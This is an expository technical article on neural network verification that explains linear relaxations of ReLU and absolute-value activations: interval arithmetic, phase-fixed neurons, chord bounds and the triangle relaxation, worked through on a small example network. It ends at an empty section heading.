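# Linear relaxations of ReLU and absolute-value activations in neural network verification

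## Neural network verification and the role of activation functions

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably for every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this because it tries inputs one at a time, and even a small region contains far too many to try. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, has to reason about the whole region at once. The main obstacle is the activation function, the one nonlinear step inside each neuron. According to Shmuel and Katz (2026) in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, current verifiers rely on linear relaxation, which replaces the activation function with straight lines that enclose it.

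### What a network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a chain of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, then adds the products and a constant, the bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, x. The neuron applies its activation function to x and passes the result, the post-activation, to the next layer. The output layer usually has no activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which a verifier then treats as constants.

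The most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The absolute value, Abs(x) = |x|, also keeps positive numbers unchanged but flips the sign of negative ones. Both functions consist of two straight pieces, or phases, that meet at x = 0. The pieces are the constant 0 and the line x for ReLU, and the lines −x and x for Abs. Abs can be written in terms of ReLU as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

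Shmuel and Katz illustrate their method on a small network that contains both kinds of unit. It has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each between −1 and 1. With small letters for pre-activations and capitals for post-activations, it computes:

- First hidden layer: a₁ = v₁ + 1, a₂ = 2v₁ − 3v₂, a₃ = v₂, then A₁ = |a₁|, A₂ = |a₂|, A₃ = |a₃|.
- Second hidden layer: c₁ = A₁ + A₂ − A₃, c₂ = A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + 2, then C₁ = ReLU(c₁), C₂ = ReLU(c₂).
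- Output: y = 26.1 − C₁ − 3C₂.

For v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = −0.6, the first layer's pre-activations are 1.4, 2.6 and −0.6, and its post-activations are 1.4, 2.6 and 0.6. The second layer has pre-activations 3.4 and 0.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is 26.1 − 3.4 − 0.6 = 22.1.

### The verification question

In its standard form the question concerns a network with one output and a box of inputs, meaning one interval for each input. The task is to prove that the output stays above 0 at every point of the box. The calculation just made settles this for a single point of the square and says nothing about the rest. (Shmuel and Katz use the opposite sign: for them an output above 0 is the unsafe outcome, so the same point counts as a violation. Multiplying the output by −1 converts one convention into the other, apart from the borderline value 0.)

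Many practical requirements fit this form after a small change to the network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property requires the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" not to exceed 1500 when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. Appending a final neuron that computes 1500 minus the score turns this into a requirement that the output never fall below 0.

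Local robustness takes one more step to express in the standard form. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. It is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input changes its choice. If "small" means that each pixel of an image may change by at most some ε, the permitted images form a box around the original. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, append a layer that subtracts every other class's score from the score of the original class. If a ten-digit classifier is given a picture of a 7, this layer produces nine differences. The network still answers 7 as long as all nine stay above 0, so checking robustness means answering nine questions of the standard form. Robustness queries are also common in the field's annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural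 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give an example of a contest problem that consists of one handwritten digit, one ε and a time limit.

### Why the activations make it hard

Without activation functions, the question is trivial. Every layer is then an affine map, a weighted sum plus a constant, and a chain of affine maps is equivalent to a single one, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2025). Finding the minimum of an affine function over a box requires no search, because the minimum occurs where each input with a positive coefficient takes its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient takes its highest. For 2v₁ − 3v₂ on the square above, the minimum is −5, at v₁ = −1 and v₂ = 1.

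With ReLU or Abs units, the network is affine only on the parts of the box where every neuron stays in one phase. Verification can therefore proceed case by case, with the phase of every neuron fixed in each case. Each case is then a linear program, which optimizes a linear expression under linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. A neuron whose pre-activation provably stays on one side of 0 has a fixed phase and adds no cases, but k neurons with unfixed phases can produce up to 2^k combinations. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, so there could be up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

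Not every combination occurs. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three ReLUs, where three lines cut the plane into seven pieces and no input produces the eighth combination. By the same count, a single layer of 300 neurons on two inputs has at most 45,151 pieces, which is manageable. This reduction disappears with more inputs or more layers. In another of their examples, a network with one input and only four neurons per layer has 4^L pieces after L layers.

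Probably no method can avoid the enumeration altogether in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but a fast general method for solving any one of these problems would yield fast methods for all of them, and nobody has found one. Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses that must all hold together, and a clause holds if at least one of its three yes/no statements is true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The sum of these values over n clauses is n exactly when all the clauses hold, so anyone who can decide whether the network's output can reach n can solve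 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in the proof by Katz and colleagues. That proof used the violating input as the easily checked solution but did not show that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of phases and solve the rest with a linear program, which works for any piecewise-linear activation function, including Abs. They also showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of neurons with such activations is bounded, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time regardless of the number of affine neurons, which is fairly direct evidence that the activations cause the difficulty.

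Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses pairs of ReLUs to sketch a shorter hardness argument for absolute-value units. Each vertex of a graph gets an input between 0 and 1, and each edge gets a unit |vᵢ − vⱼ|. The sum of the units reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1, and there it counts the edges between the vertices set to 0 and those set to 1. Finding that maximum is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard.

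Searching for a violation is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete and so also has a polynomial-time solution only if P = NP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any input region that has an interior. Soltanalian showed that the problem remains hard when random noise is added to every weight and bias, so the hardness does not depend on delicately chosen weights. His result relies on the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithms. All of these are worst-case results, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

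### Soundness, completeness and enclosures

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász and colleagues call it sound if the property really holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either one is easy to get alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that hunts for violations for a minute and returns "true" if it finds none is complete. (Soundness here concerns the network as a function on real numbers; the floating-point arithmetic of a deployed network can deviate from it.)

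Because of the hardness results, most verifiers for large networks give up completeness, or at least a guarantee of finishing in reasonable time, rather than soundness. The contest's scoring reflects the same priorities. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

Incomplete verifiers are fast because they work with an enclosure, a simpler set that contains all the network's true behaviour and usually some impossible behaviour. If r is the lowest output in the enclosure and m is the network's true minimum, then r cannot exceed m, because the enclosure contains every output the network can produce. So if r is above 0, m is too, and the property holds for the network.

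If r is 0 or less, the result is inconclusive. The true minimum may also be negative, or it may be well above 0 while the enclosure is too loose to show it. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) stress in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that this second case makes the tightness of a relaxation so important. The point where the enclosure reaches its minimum may combine neuron values that no input produces together, so finding a real counterexample requires running a concrete input through the actual network and seeing the output fail.

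### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest enclosure gives each neuron only an interval. Interval arithmetic computes these intervals layer by layer. When it adds two quantities, it adds their lower bounds and adds their upper bounds. When it subtracts one from another, the new lower bound is the first quantity's lower bound minus the second's upper bound, and the new upper bound is the first's upper bound minus the second's lower bound. It applies ReLU to each end of an interval separately. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

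In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) use a toy steering network to show what goes wrong. Its inputs are an intruder's distance s, between 4 and 6, and approach angle t, between 1 and 5. Two hidden ReLU neurons compute 2s + 3t and s + t, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The steering angle must stay below 20.

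The first neuron's interval is [11, 27] and the second's is [5, 11], so interval arithmetic puts the output in [0, 22]. The proof fails because 22 is more than 20. But an output of 22 would require the first neuron to be 27, which happens only at s = 6 and t = 5, and the second to be 5, which happens only at s = 4 and t = 1, so no input can produce it. Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem, because both neurons depend on the same inputs but interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

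Keeping the formulas solves the problem in this case. Both pre-activations are positive throughout the box, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is (2s + 3t) − (s + t) = s + 2t, which lies between 6 and 16. In the standard form, 20 minus the angle has a true minimum of 4, whereas interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of only −2. If a pre-activation could take either sign, no single linear formula would describe the neuron's output, and Wang and colleagues used plain intervals at such neurons. Linear relaxations instead use two linear formulas there, one below the activation function and one above.

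### From case-based solvers to bound propagation

The early tools reasoned by cases. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated verifiers before 2017 could handle perhaps 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Their own solver, Reluplex, extended the simplex method for linear programs to assume a phase for a ReLU only when necessary, and it could handle the 300-neuron aircraft networks. In the same year, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, combined a search over phases with what later authors call the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region around a ReLU's graph, which let his solver discard many combinations of phases at once. From 2018 on, researchers turned to methods that propagate bounds through the network without calling a solver. Wang and colleagues' ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on the properties they tested.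 The survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, lists Fast-Lin and CROWN in 2018 and DeepPoly in 2019, all of which propagate linear bounds. Later tools combined these faster bounds with case reasoning. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that won the 2026 contest, propagates linear bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem into cases when the bounds alone are too weak.

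## Neurons whose phase is fixed

A neuron needs a relaxation only if it can be in either phase. Let [l, u] be an interval that provably contains the neuron's pre-activation x for every input in the region. Unless 0 lies strictly inside this interval, the neuron stays on one straight piece, and the formula for that piece describes it exactly. Shmuel and Katz write the four possible cases as pairs of bounds:

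| Activation | Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | l ≥ 0 | x | x |
| ReLU | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abs | l ≥ 0 | x | x |
| Abs | u ≤ 0 | −x | −x |

In every row the lower and upper lines coincide, so the true post-activation lies exactly on that line and the relaxation introduces no error.

A neuron still counts as fixed when 0 is an endpoint of its interval. On [0, 2], the only point that also belongs to the other piece is x = 0, where both pieces equal 0, so the line x is exact on the whole interval. In the example network, a₁ = v₁ + 1 and v₁ ranges over [−1, 1], so a₁ ranges over [0, 2] and A₁ = v₁ + 1 holds exactly on the whole square. A verifier that required l > 0 would still be sound, but it would relax this neuron unnecessarily. The other two neurons in the layer need relaxing because a₂ ranges over [−5, 5] and a₃ over [−1, 1].

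An inactive ReLU (one with u ≤ 0) and an Abs unit in its negative phase can both be represented exactly, but they affect later layers differently. Suppose the input x lies in [−3, −1]. The ReLU outputs 0, as it would for any wider interval with u ≤ 0, so a verifier can delete the neuron along with its weights. The Abs unit outputs −x, which ranges over [1, 3]. This interval is as wide as the original, and the output still depends on the network's inputs, with the sign of every coefficient reversed. The verifier therefore has to keep the formula −x, which can be useful when the reversed terms cancel against others.

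### How a phase becomes fixed

The simplest way to fix phases is to consider a smaller input region. In a box where each input stays within 0.03 of its value at the point (0.4, −0.6) from the earlier calculation, a₁ lies in [1.37, 1.43], a₂ in [2.45, 2.75] and a₃ in [−0.63, −0.57]. All three phases are fixed, with A₁ = v₁ + 1, A₂ = 2v₁ − 3v₂ and A₃ = −v₂.

These formulas can fix phases in the next layer too. Plain interval arithmetic puts c₂ = A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + 2 in [−0.01, 0.41], which extends just below zero and so doesn't fix the phase. Substituting the formulas gives c₂ = −v₁ + 4v₂ + 3, which lies in [0.05, 0.35], so C₂ = c₂. Similarly, c₁ = 3v₁ − 2v₂ + 1 lies in [3.25, 3.55]. Every phase is now fixed, and the network reduces to y = 16.1 − 10v₂ on this box, so the output ranges over exactly [21.8, 22.4].

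Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, use the same substitution wherever a ReLU is certainly active, much as Wang and colleagues did, and call this improved interval arithmetic. They counted unfixed neurons in the third layer of a small digit classifier, using the same network and input regions for each method. Plain interval arithmetic left an average of 70.0 neurons unfixed, improved interval arithmetic left 43.4, and an exact verifier that computes its bounds with linear programs left 31.7. More than half of the 70 were therefore unfixed only because the bounds were loose. A neuron counts as fixed only if the verifier has proved its phase, so a neuron that never changes phase may still count as unfixed.

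Suppose a first analysis gives the interval [−0.2, 3] for a ReLU neuron's input x. The neuron's phase is not fixed, so the verifier has to enclose the ReLU between two different lines. A second analysis, with better bounds on the earlier layers, shows that x lies in [0.1, 3.4]. Both intervals are sound, so x lies in their overlap, [0.1, 3], and the neuron's output is exactly x. Later tightening cannot undo this, because it never decreases the lower bound, so a bound l ≥ 0 stays nonnegative. Similarly, an upper bound of at most 0 remains so because tightening never increases it.

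The argument depends on the verifier keeping its old bounds. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) give an example in which bounds recalculated from scratch would no longer show that a neuron's phase is fixed. Their network computes the larger of two inputs p and q, each between 0 and 1, as ReLU(p) + ReLU(q − p). They cut the input square along its diagonal and enclose the half where q ≥ p in a tilted box. The box extends beyond the square to points with p = −0.5, so on its own it gives the first neuron the interval [−0.5, 1]. Their tool takes the larger of the old and new lower bounds and the smaller of the upper bounds, which preserves the interval [0, 1] it had already proved.

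In the same network, shrinking the region does not always fix a neuron's phase. The second neuron changes phase where p = q. Suppose a verifier halves the range of p n times, keeping the upper half each time, while q ranges over [a, 1] with a < 1. Then q − p ranges from a − 1 to 1/2ⁿ, so the phase is not fixed, however large n is.

Verifiers can also shrink the region during verification. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) does this using linear inequalities that any remaining counterexample must satisfy. If v₁ + v₂ ≤ −1 were such an inequality in the example network, neither input could be above 0, because the other is at least −1. The square would shrink to [−1, 0] in both directions, and a₃ would have a fixed phase. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unfixed neurons, Zhou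 and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

### Preprocessing in Marabou 2.0

Marabou represents a network as a list of linear and piecewise-linear constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a preprocessing pass that repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints. When the bounds fix a neuron's phase, its piecewise-linear constraint becomes linear, and the solver never has to consider cases for it. The preprocessor then merges variables it has found to be equal and eliminates constants. This can remove fixed ReLUs from the problem, because an active ReLU's output equals its input and an inactive ReLU's output is 0.

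Version 1 of Marabou already had this bound-propagation pass, but it could become a bottleneck. Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made the pass about 60 times faster. That figure covers only the pass, not verification as a whole.

Phases can also become fixed after preprocessing. Marabou records each piecewise-linear constraint as active, inactive or unfixed, and it recomputes bounds through the network whenever the search reaches a new state, for example by assuming a phase for some neuron. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method based on the same observation, that a neuron's phase may be unfixed over the full region but fixed over the part the verifier is currently examining.

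### Why the number of unfixed neurons matters

Only unfixed neurons add cases, so their number matters much more than the total number of neurons. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unfixed, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unfixed. According to *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026), standard encodings for mixed-integer programming (linear programming in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) use one 0-or-1 variable for each unfixed ReLU and none for the others.

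*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) provides probably the cleanest evidence that the number of unfixed neurons matters, because its tool, ReluSplitter, changes that number without changing the network's outputs. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that neurons with fixed phases become unfixed, and the correct answer to the verification question stays the same. The rewritten problems are significantly harder for current verifiers. The identity x = 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) shows how such a rewrite is possible. Applied to the neuron with interval [0.1, 3], it replaces one fixed ReLU with two unfixed ones, whose intervals are [−0.9, 2] and [−2, 0.9]. Ladner and colleagues list ReluSplitter among the contest's benchmarks, with some problems generated from the aircraft networks. The generated problems get three times the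 usual time limit.

The count is still only a rough measure, partly because some unfixed neurons need no cases at all. In the example network, finding the highest output means minimizing C₁ + 3C₂. A solver can replace C₁ with a variable t constrained by t ≥ 0 and t ≥ c₁, because minimizing the sum lowers t to ReLU(c₁). The same works for C₂. Verification requires the lowest output, which means maximizing the sum. This would raise t above ReLU(c₁), so the solver has to treat the two phases as separate cases. Xu and colleagues derive this from the formula ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. They show that it halves the number of 0-or-1 variables for the last hidden layer, counted over the lower-bound and upper-bound problems together, but not for earlier layers. Their encoding reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with the standard one.

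### Training networks to have fixed phases

Unfixed neurons slow verification, so Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train networks that have fewer of them. A neuron's phase is fixed when l and u have the same sign, so they reward a larger product l·u by adding the penalty −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron to the training objective. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, a few neurons with very wide intervals cannot dominate the total penalty. The penalty is about 1 for the interval [−2, 3], −0.38 for [−0.2, 3] and −0.86 for [0.1, 3]. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to run during training. These bounds may make some fixed neurons appear unfixed, but they never make an unfixed neuron appear fixed.

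The penalty was the last of several changes to the training. The table below shows the results on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Unfixed ReLUs | Solving time (s) | Test accuracy | Proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (on inputs altered to mislead the network) | 1517.9 | 2970.43 | 99.17% | 19.00% |
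| Penalty on large weights | 505.3 | 21.99 | 99.00% | 82.17% |
| Smallest weights set to 0 | 502.7 | 11.71 | 98.99% | 89.13% |
| ReLUs that rarely change phase removed | 278.2 | 6.43 | 98.94% | 91.58% |
| Stability penalty | 101.0 | 0.49 | 98.68% | 94.33% |

(Counts and times are averages per image. The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each instead of two minutes.)

The stability penalty made verification 13 times faster here and lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. A heavier penalty reduced the number of unfixed ReLUs to 16% of the number without a penalty, made verification 65 times faster, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. With ε = 8/255, the penalty reduced the number of unfixed ReLUs from 665.9 to 54.2 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09%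 to 20.27%, but it lowered test accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. A network probably needs some neurons that switch phase near its inputs to classify harder images well, as Xiao and colleagues suggest.

Their results also show that solving time depends on more than the number of unfixed ReLUs. Setting the smallest weights to 0 removed fewer than three unfixed ReLUs on average but nearly halved the solving time, because sparser weights make each linear program easier to solve. They also found that some problems with few unfixed ReLUs took a long time to solve, but did not explain why.

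### The effect of the input region

If one input region contains another, any neuron that switches phase in the smaller region also does so in the larger one, so the true number of unfixed neurons cannot fall as the region grows. In the example network, all five neurons are fixed when the inputs vary by 0.03 around (0.4, −0.6). When they vary by 0.1, the interval of c₂ becomes [−0.3, 0.7], so one neuron is unfixed. On the full square, only a₁ is still fixed.

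Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025), measured this growth on trained networks. They compared the stability penalty with a method of their own, which searches for a nearby input that changes the neurons' behavior as much as possible and trains the network to reduce the change. It needs no bounds on the neurons. They trained both digit classifiers below with ε = 0.3 and then tried to verify them at three sizes of region, with a limit of two minutes per image:

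| ε | Fixed neurons, stability penalty | Proved robust | Fixed neurons, Liu and colleagues' method | Proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 68.0% | 96.4% | 84.7% | 97.2% |
| 0.2 | 25.2% | 79.0% | 64.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 60.1% |

Liu and colleagues argue that the stability penalty depends on bounds that shift when ε changes. That may be part of the explanation, but the network does worst at the ε used in training. Although they used a different verifier, Xiao and colleagues also did much better at ε = 0.3 with their full recipe, including the sparser weights, proving 80.68% of test images robust. The table is therefore better evidence of how the region's size affects results than of which method is better.

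Verification can fail on a large network even when a high share of its neurons are fixed. Liu and colleagues' method kept 52.5% of the neurons fixed at ε = 0.3 on a classifier with about 1.9 million parameters, roughly 12 times as many as the one in the table, but the verifier could not prove any image robust within the time limit.

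## Linear bounds for a ReLU with an unfixed phase

On the full input square of the example network, the first ReLU can be in either phase. Interval arithmetic puts A₁ in [0, 2], A₂ in [0, 5] and A₃ in [0, 1], so c₁ = A₁ + A₂ − A₃ lies in [−1, 7]. The verifier therefore needs two different lines to bound ReLU(x) on the interval, one from above and one from below. From here on, l < 0 < u.

### The upper line

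Over [l, u], the graph of the ReLU starts at the point (l, 0), stays flat until (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The chord joins the two ends. It rises by u over a distance of u − l, which gives the bound

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For the interval [−1, 7], the chord is (7/8)(x + 1). (The denominator is the width of the interval, u − l, and not u + l, a misprint in Shmuel and Katz.)

The bound is sound because the ReLU is convex, so a chord between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. This can also be checked on each piece. For negative x, the ReLU is 0 and the chord is at least 0 because x ≥ l. For positive x, the ReLU is x, and the chord minus x is −l(u − x)/(u − l), which is nonnegative because l < 0 and x ≤ u.

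The chord is also the best possible upper line. Any sound upper line must be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u, since those are the ReLU's values there. Subtracting the chord from such a line gives another straight line that is nonnegative at both endpoints, and so nonnegative between them. Every sound upper line therefore lies on or above the chord throughout [l, u]. It also follows that an upper line is sound exactly when it meets the two endpoint conditions.

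*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, lists a family of sound upper lines a(x − l), where the slope a can be any value of at least u/(u − l). These lines all pass through (l, 0), and the chord is the lowest. No concave (downward-bending) upper bound is tighter than the chord, because a concave function that is at or above the ReLU at both l and u stays on or above the chord between them.

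### How large the error is

The gap between the chord and the ReLU grows from 0 at x = l to its maximum at x = 0, then shrinks back to 0 at x = u. This maximum is the chord's height at x = 0, which is −lu/(u − l). For [−1, 7] it is 7/8.

Interval arithmetic uses a simpler upper bound, the flat line y = u. The table compares the two upper bounds on [−1, 7]. The third row gives the value of c₁ at the input (0.4, −0.6).

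| x | ReLU(x) | Chord | Flat line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 7 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.85 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The flat line's largest error is 7, eight times the chord's. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) points out a second disadvantage: an interval discards the relation between a neuron's input and its output. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x) − x, whose true maximum is 1, at x = −1. The chord gives the upper bound (7/8)(x + 1) − x = 7/8 − x/8, which is also at most 1. The flat line gives 7 − x, which can be as large as 8. This is the dependency problem again, and the chord avoids it here because its formula still contains x.

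These losses accumulate over layers. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, compared the two approaches on a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. For a small input region, the first output's true range was within [1.81, 1.85]. A relaxation built from chords and lower lines followed the true set of outputs closely, while layer-by-layer intervals gave [−11.68, 13.47], which is about 600 times too wide and useless for almost any proof. The relaxation also became much weaker on larger regions, and a random network is weak evidence about trained ones, as Wong and Kolter acknowledge.

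Taking the reciprocal of the formula for the largest error e gives 1/e = 1/u + 1/(−l). So e is smaller than both u and −l, but at least half of the smaller one, which means the bound nearer to 0 mostly determines the error. On [−1, 7] the error is 0.875, but on [−0.01, 7], which is about as wide, it is just under 0.01. If l stays at −1 while u grows from 7 to 99, the error only rises to 0.99, and it never reaches 1 however large u gets.

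As l approaches 0, the chord approaches the line x, and as u approaches 0, it approaches the constant 0. These limits are the exact formulas for the two fixed phases, so the bound doesn't jump when a neuron's phase becomes fixed. By contrast, the flat line is still off by 7 at x = 0 on [−0.01, 7], even though l is almost 0.

For a given interval width, the chord's maximum error is largest when the interval is centered on 0, where it equals a quarter of the width. This is the case for the second ReLU in the example network. Interval arithmetic puts c₂ in [−4, 4], so the chord is (x + 4)/2 and its maximum error is 2. The interval of c₁ is equally wide, but its maximum error is less than half as large.

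Narrower intervals also give better chords. The true range of c₁ on the square is [−2/3, 6], slightly narrower than [−1, 7]. With this range, a verifier could use the chord 0.9(x + 2/3), which has a largest error of 0.6 instead of 0.875. Narrowing the interval never makes the chord worse, because the old chord is still a sound upper line on the new interval and so cannot lie below the new chord.

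### The lower lines

No single lower line is best. The usual candidates are the lines αx, which all pass through the corner of the graph at (0, 0). Such a line is sound exactly when α is between 0 and 1:

- For positive x, αx must not exceed x, which means that α is at most 1.
- For negative x, αx must not exceed 0, which means that α is at least 0.

The interval contains both positive and negative numbers, so both conditions apply. At the extremes, α = 0 gives the phase line 0 and α = 1 gives the phase line x.

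The same reasoning covers some related activation functions, such as the parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope a instead of replacing them with 0. An ordinary ReLU is the case a = 0. If a is between 0 and 1, the second condition becomes α ≥ a, so α can be anything from a to 1. Le and colleagues verify a decoder that uses parametric ReLUs to reconstruct images sent over wireless channels.

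A verifier loses nothing by considering only the lines αx, because every other sound lower line lies on or below one of them. Take any sound lower line ax + b. At x = 0 the ReLU is 0, so b cannot be positive. There are three possibilities for the slope:

- If a is between 0 and 1, the line ax is sound and at least as high, since b is at most 0.
- If a is greater than 1, compare the line with x. At x = u, soundness requires au + b to be at most u. At x = l, al + b is below l, because l is negative, a is greater than 1 and b is not positive. So x is at least as high at both ends, and therefore on the whole interval.
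- If a is negative, compare the line with 0. At x = l, soundness requires al + b to be at most 0, and at x = u both au and b are at most 0. So the line 0 is at least as high at both ends.

On [−1, 7], for example, 2x − 7 is a sound lower line that touches the ReLU at x = 7 but lies below x everywhere else. Similarly, −x − 1 is sound and touches the ReLU at x = −1 but lies below 0 everywhere else.

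Increasing α raises the line αx at positive x and lowers it at negative x. The error is (1 − α)x for positive x and −αx for negative x. On [−1, 7], the line 0 is exact for negative x and off by 7 at x = 7, while the line x is exact for positive x and off by 1 at x = −1. Which line gives the better final bound depends on the rest of the network, so verifiers set α by a rule of thumb or by numerical optimization.

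### The triangle relaxation

A single line cannot follow the bend in the ReLU, but two inequalities can. Writing y for the post-activation, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The chord and the two lower lines, y = 0 and y = x, enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The side from (l, 0) to (0, 0) has length −l, and the opposite corner is at height u, so the area is −lu/2. This gives 3.5 for the interval [−1, 7] and 8 for [−4, 4].

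This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over the interval, meaning the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The graph consists of two sides of the triangle, so the triangle contains it. All three corners lie on the graph, and a convex region contains the segment between any two of its points, so any convex region that contains the graph must contain the entire triangle.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove a general version for any bounded activation function on an interval. The convex hull is the region between the greatest convex function that stays below the activation and the smallest concave function that stays above it. Because the ReLU is already convex, the lower function is the ReLU itself, max(0, x), and the upper one is the chord. No convex relaxation that treats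 the neuron alone, as a function of its pre-activation, can be tighter than the convex hull.

### Using both lower lines or only one

A linear program can include any number of linear inequalities, so it can use all three that define the triangle for each unfixed ReLU. The solver finds the lowest output that satisfies them all. Suppose the output is 2·ReLU(x) − x, with x in [−1, 7]. This function equals |x|, so its true minimum is 0. The linear program minimizes 2y − x over the triangle. Adding y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x gives 2y ≥ x, so 2y − x cannot be negative, and the program's minimum is also 0.

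Fast propagation methods instead replace y with a formula in x, then replace x with a formula in the previous layer's neurons, and so on back to the inputs. With only one lower line, the replacement produces a single linear formula. In the example, the bound becomes 2αx − x = (2α − 1)x. Its minimum over [−1, 7] is −7 for α = 0, −1 for α = 1, and 0 only for α = 1/2. A poor choice of line can therefore loosen a bound that is exact under the triangle relaxation.

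Keeping both lines would avoid the choice, but the number of formulas would grow quickly. If a later neuron adds two unfixed ReLUs with pre-activations x₁ and x₂, its lower bounds are 0, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. With k such ReLUs there are 2^k combinations, and each could lead to several more at the next layer. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) give this growth in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* as the reason their verifier, DeepPoly, allows only one lower and one upper formula for each variable. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe fast propagation in general as solving the triangle's linear program with some of its inequalities dropped, which makes the program much easier to solve.

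The area of the relaxation shows how much precision a neuron can lose this way. If DeepPoly drops y ≥ x, the remaining region is a triangle of area u(u − l)/2. If it drops y ≥ 0, the area is −l(u − l)/2. On [−1, 7] these areas are 28 and 4, compared with 3.5 for the full triangle. Dropping y ≥ 0 enlarges the region only slightly here, while dropping y ≥ x makes it eight times as large. But area is only a rough guide to the final bound. In the example above, neither choice gave the right answer.

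Dropping y ≥ 0 makes the relaxation permit negative post-activations, such as y = −1 at x = −1, which no ReLU can produce. Singh and colleagues record l as the post-activation's lower bound in DeepPoly, even though 0 is a valid lower bound for the real neuron, because their method requires each variable's interval to contain every value that its two linear formulas allow. They rely on this requirement to keep the calculations efficient.

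### The triangle's origin and its dual form

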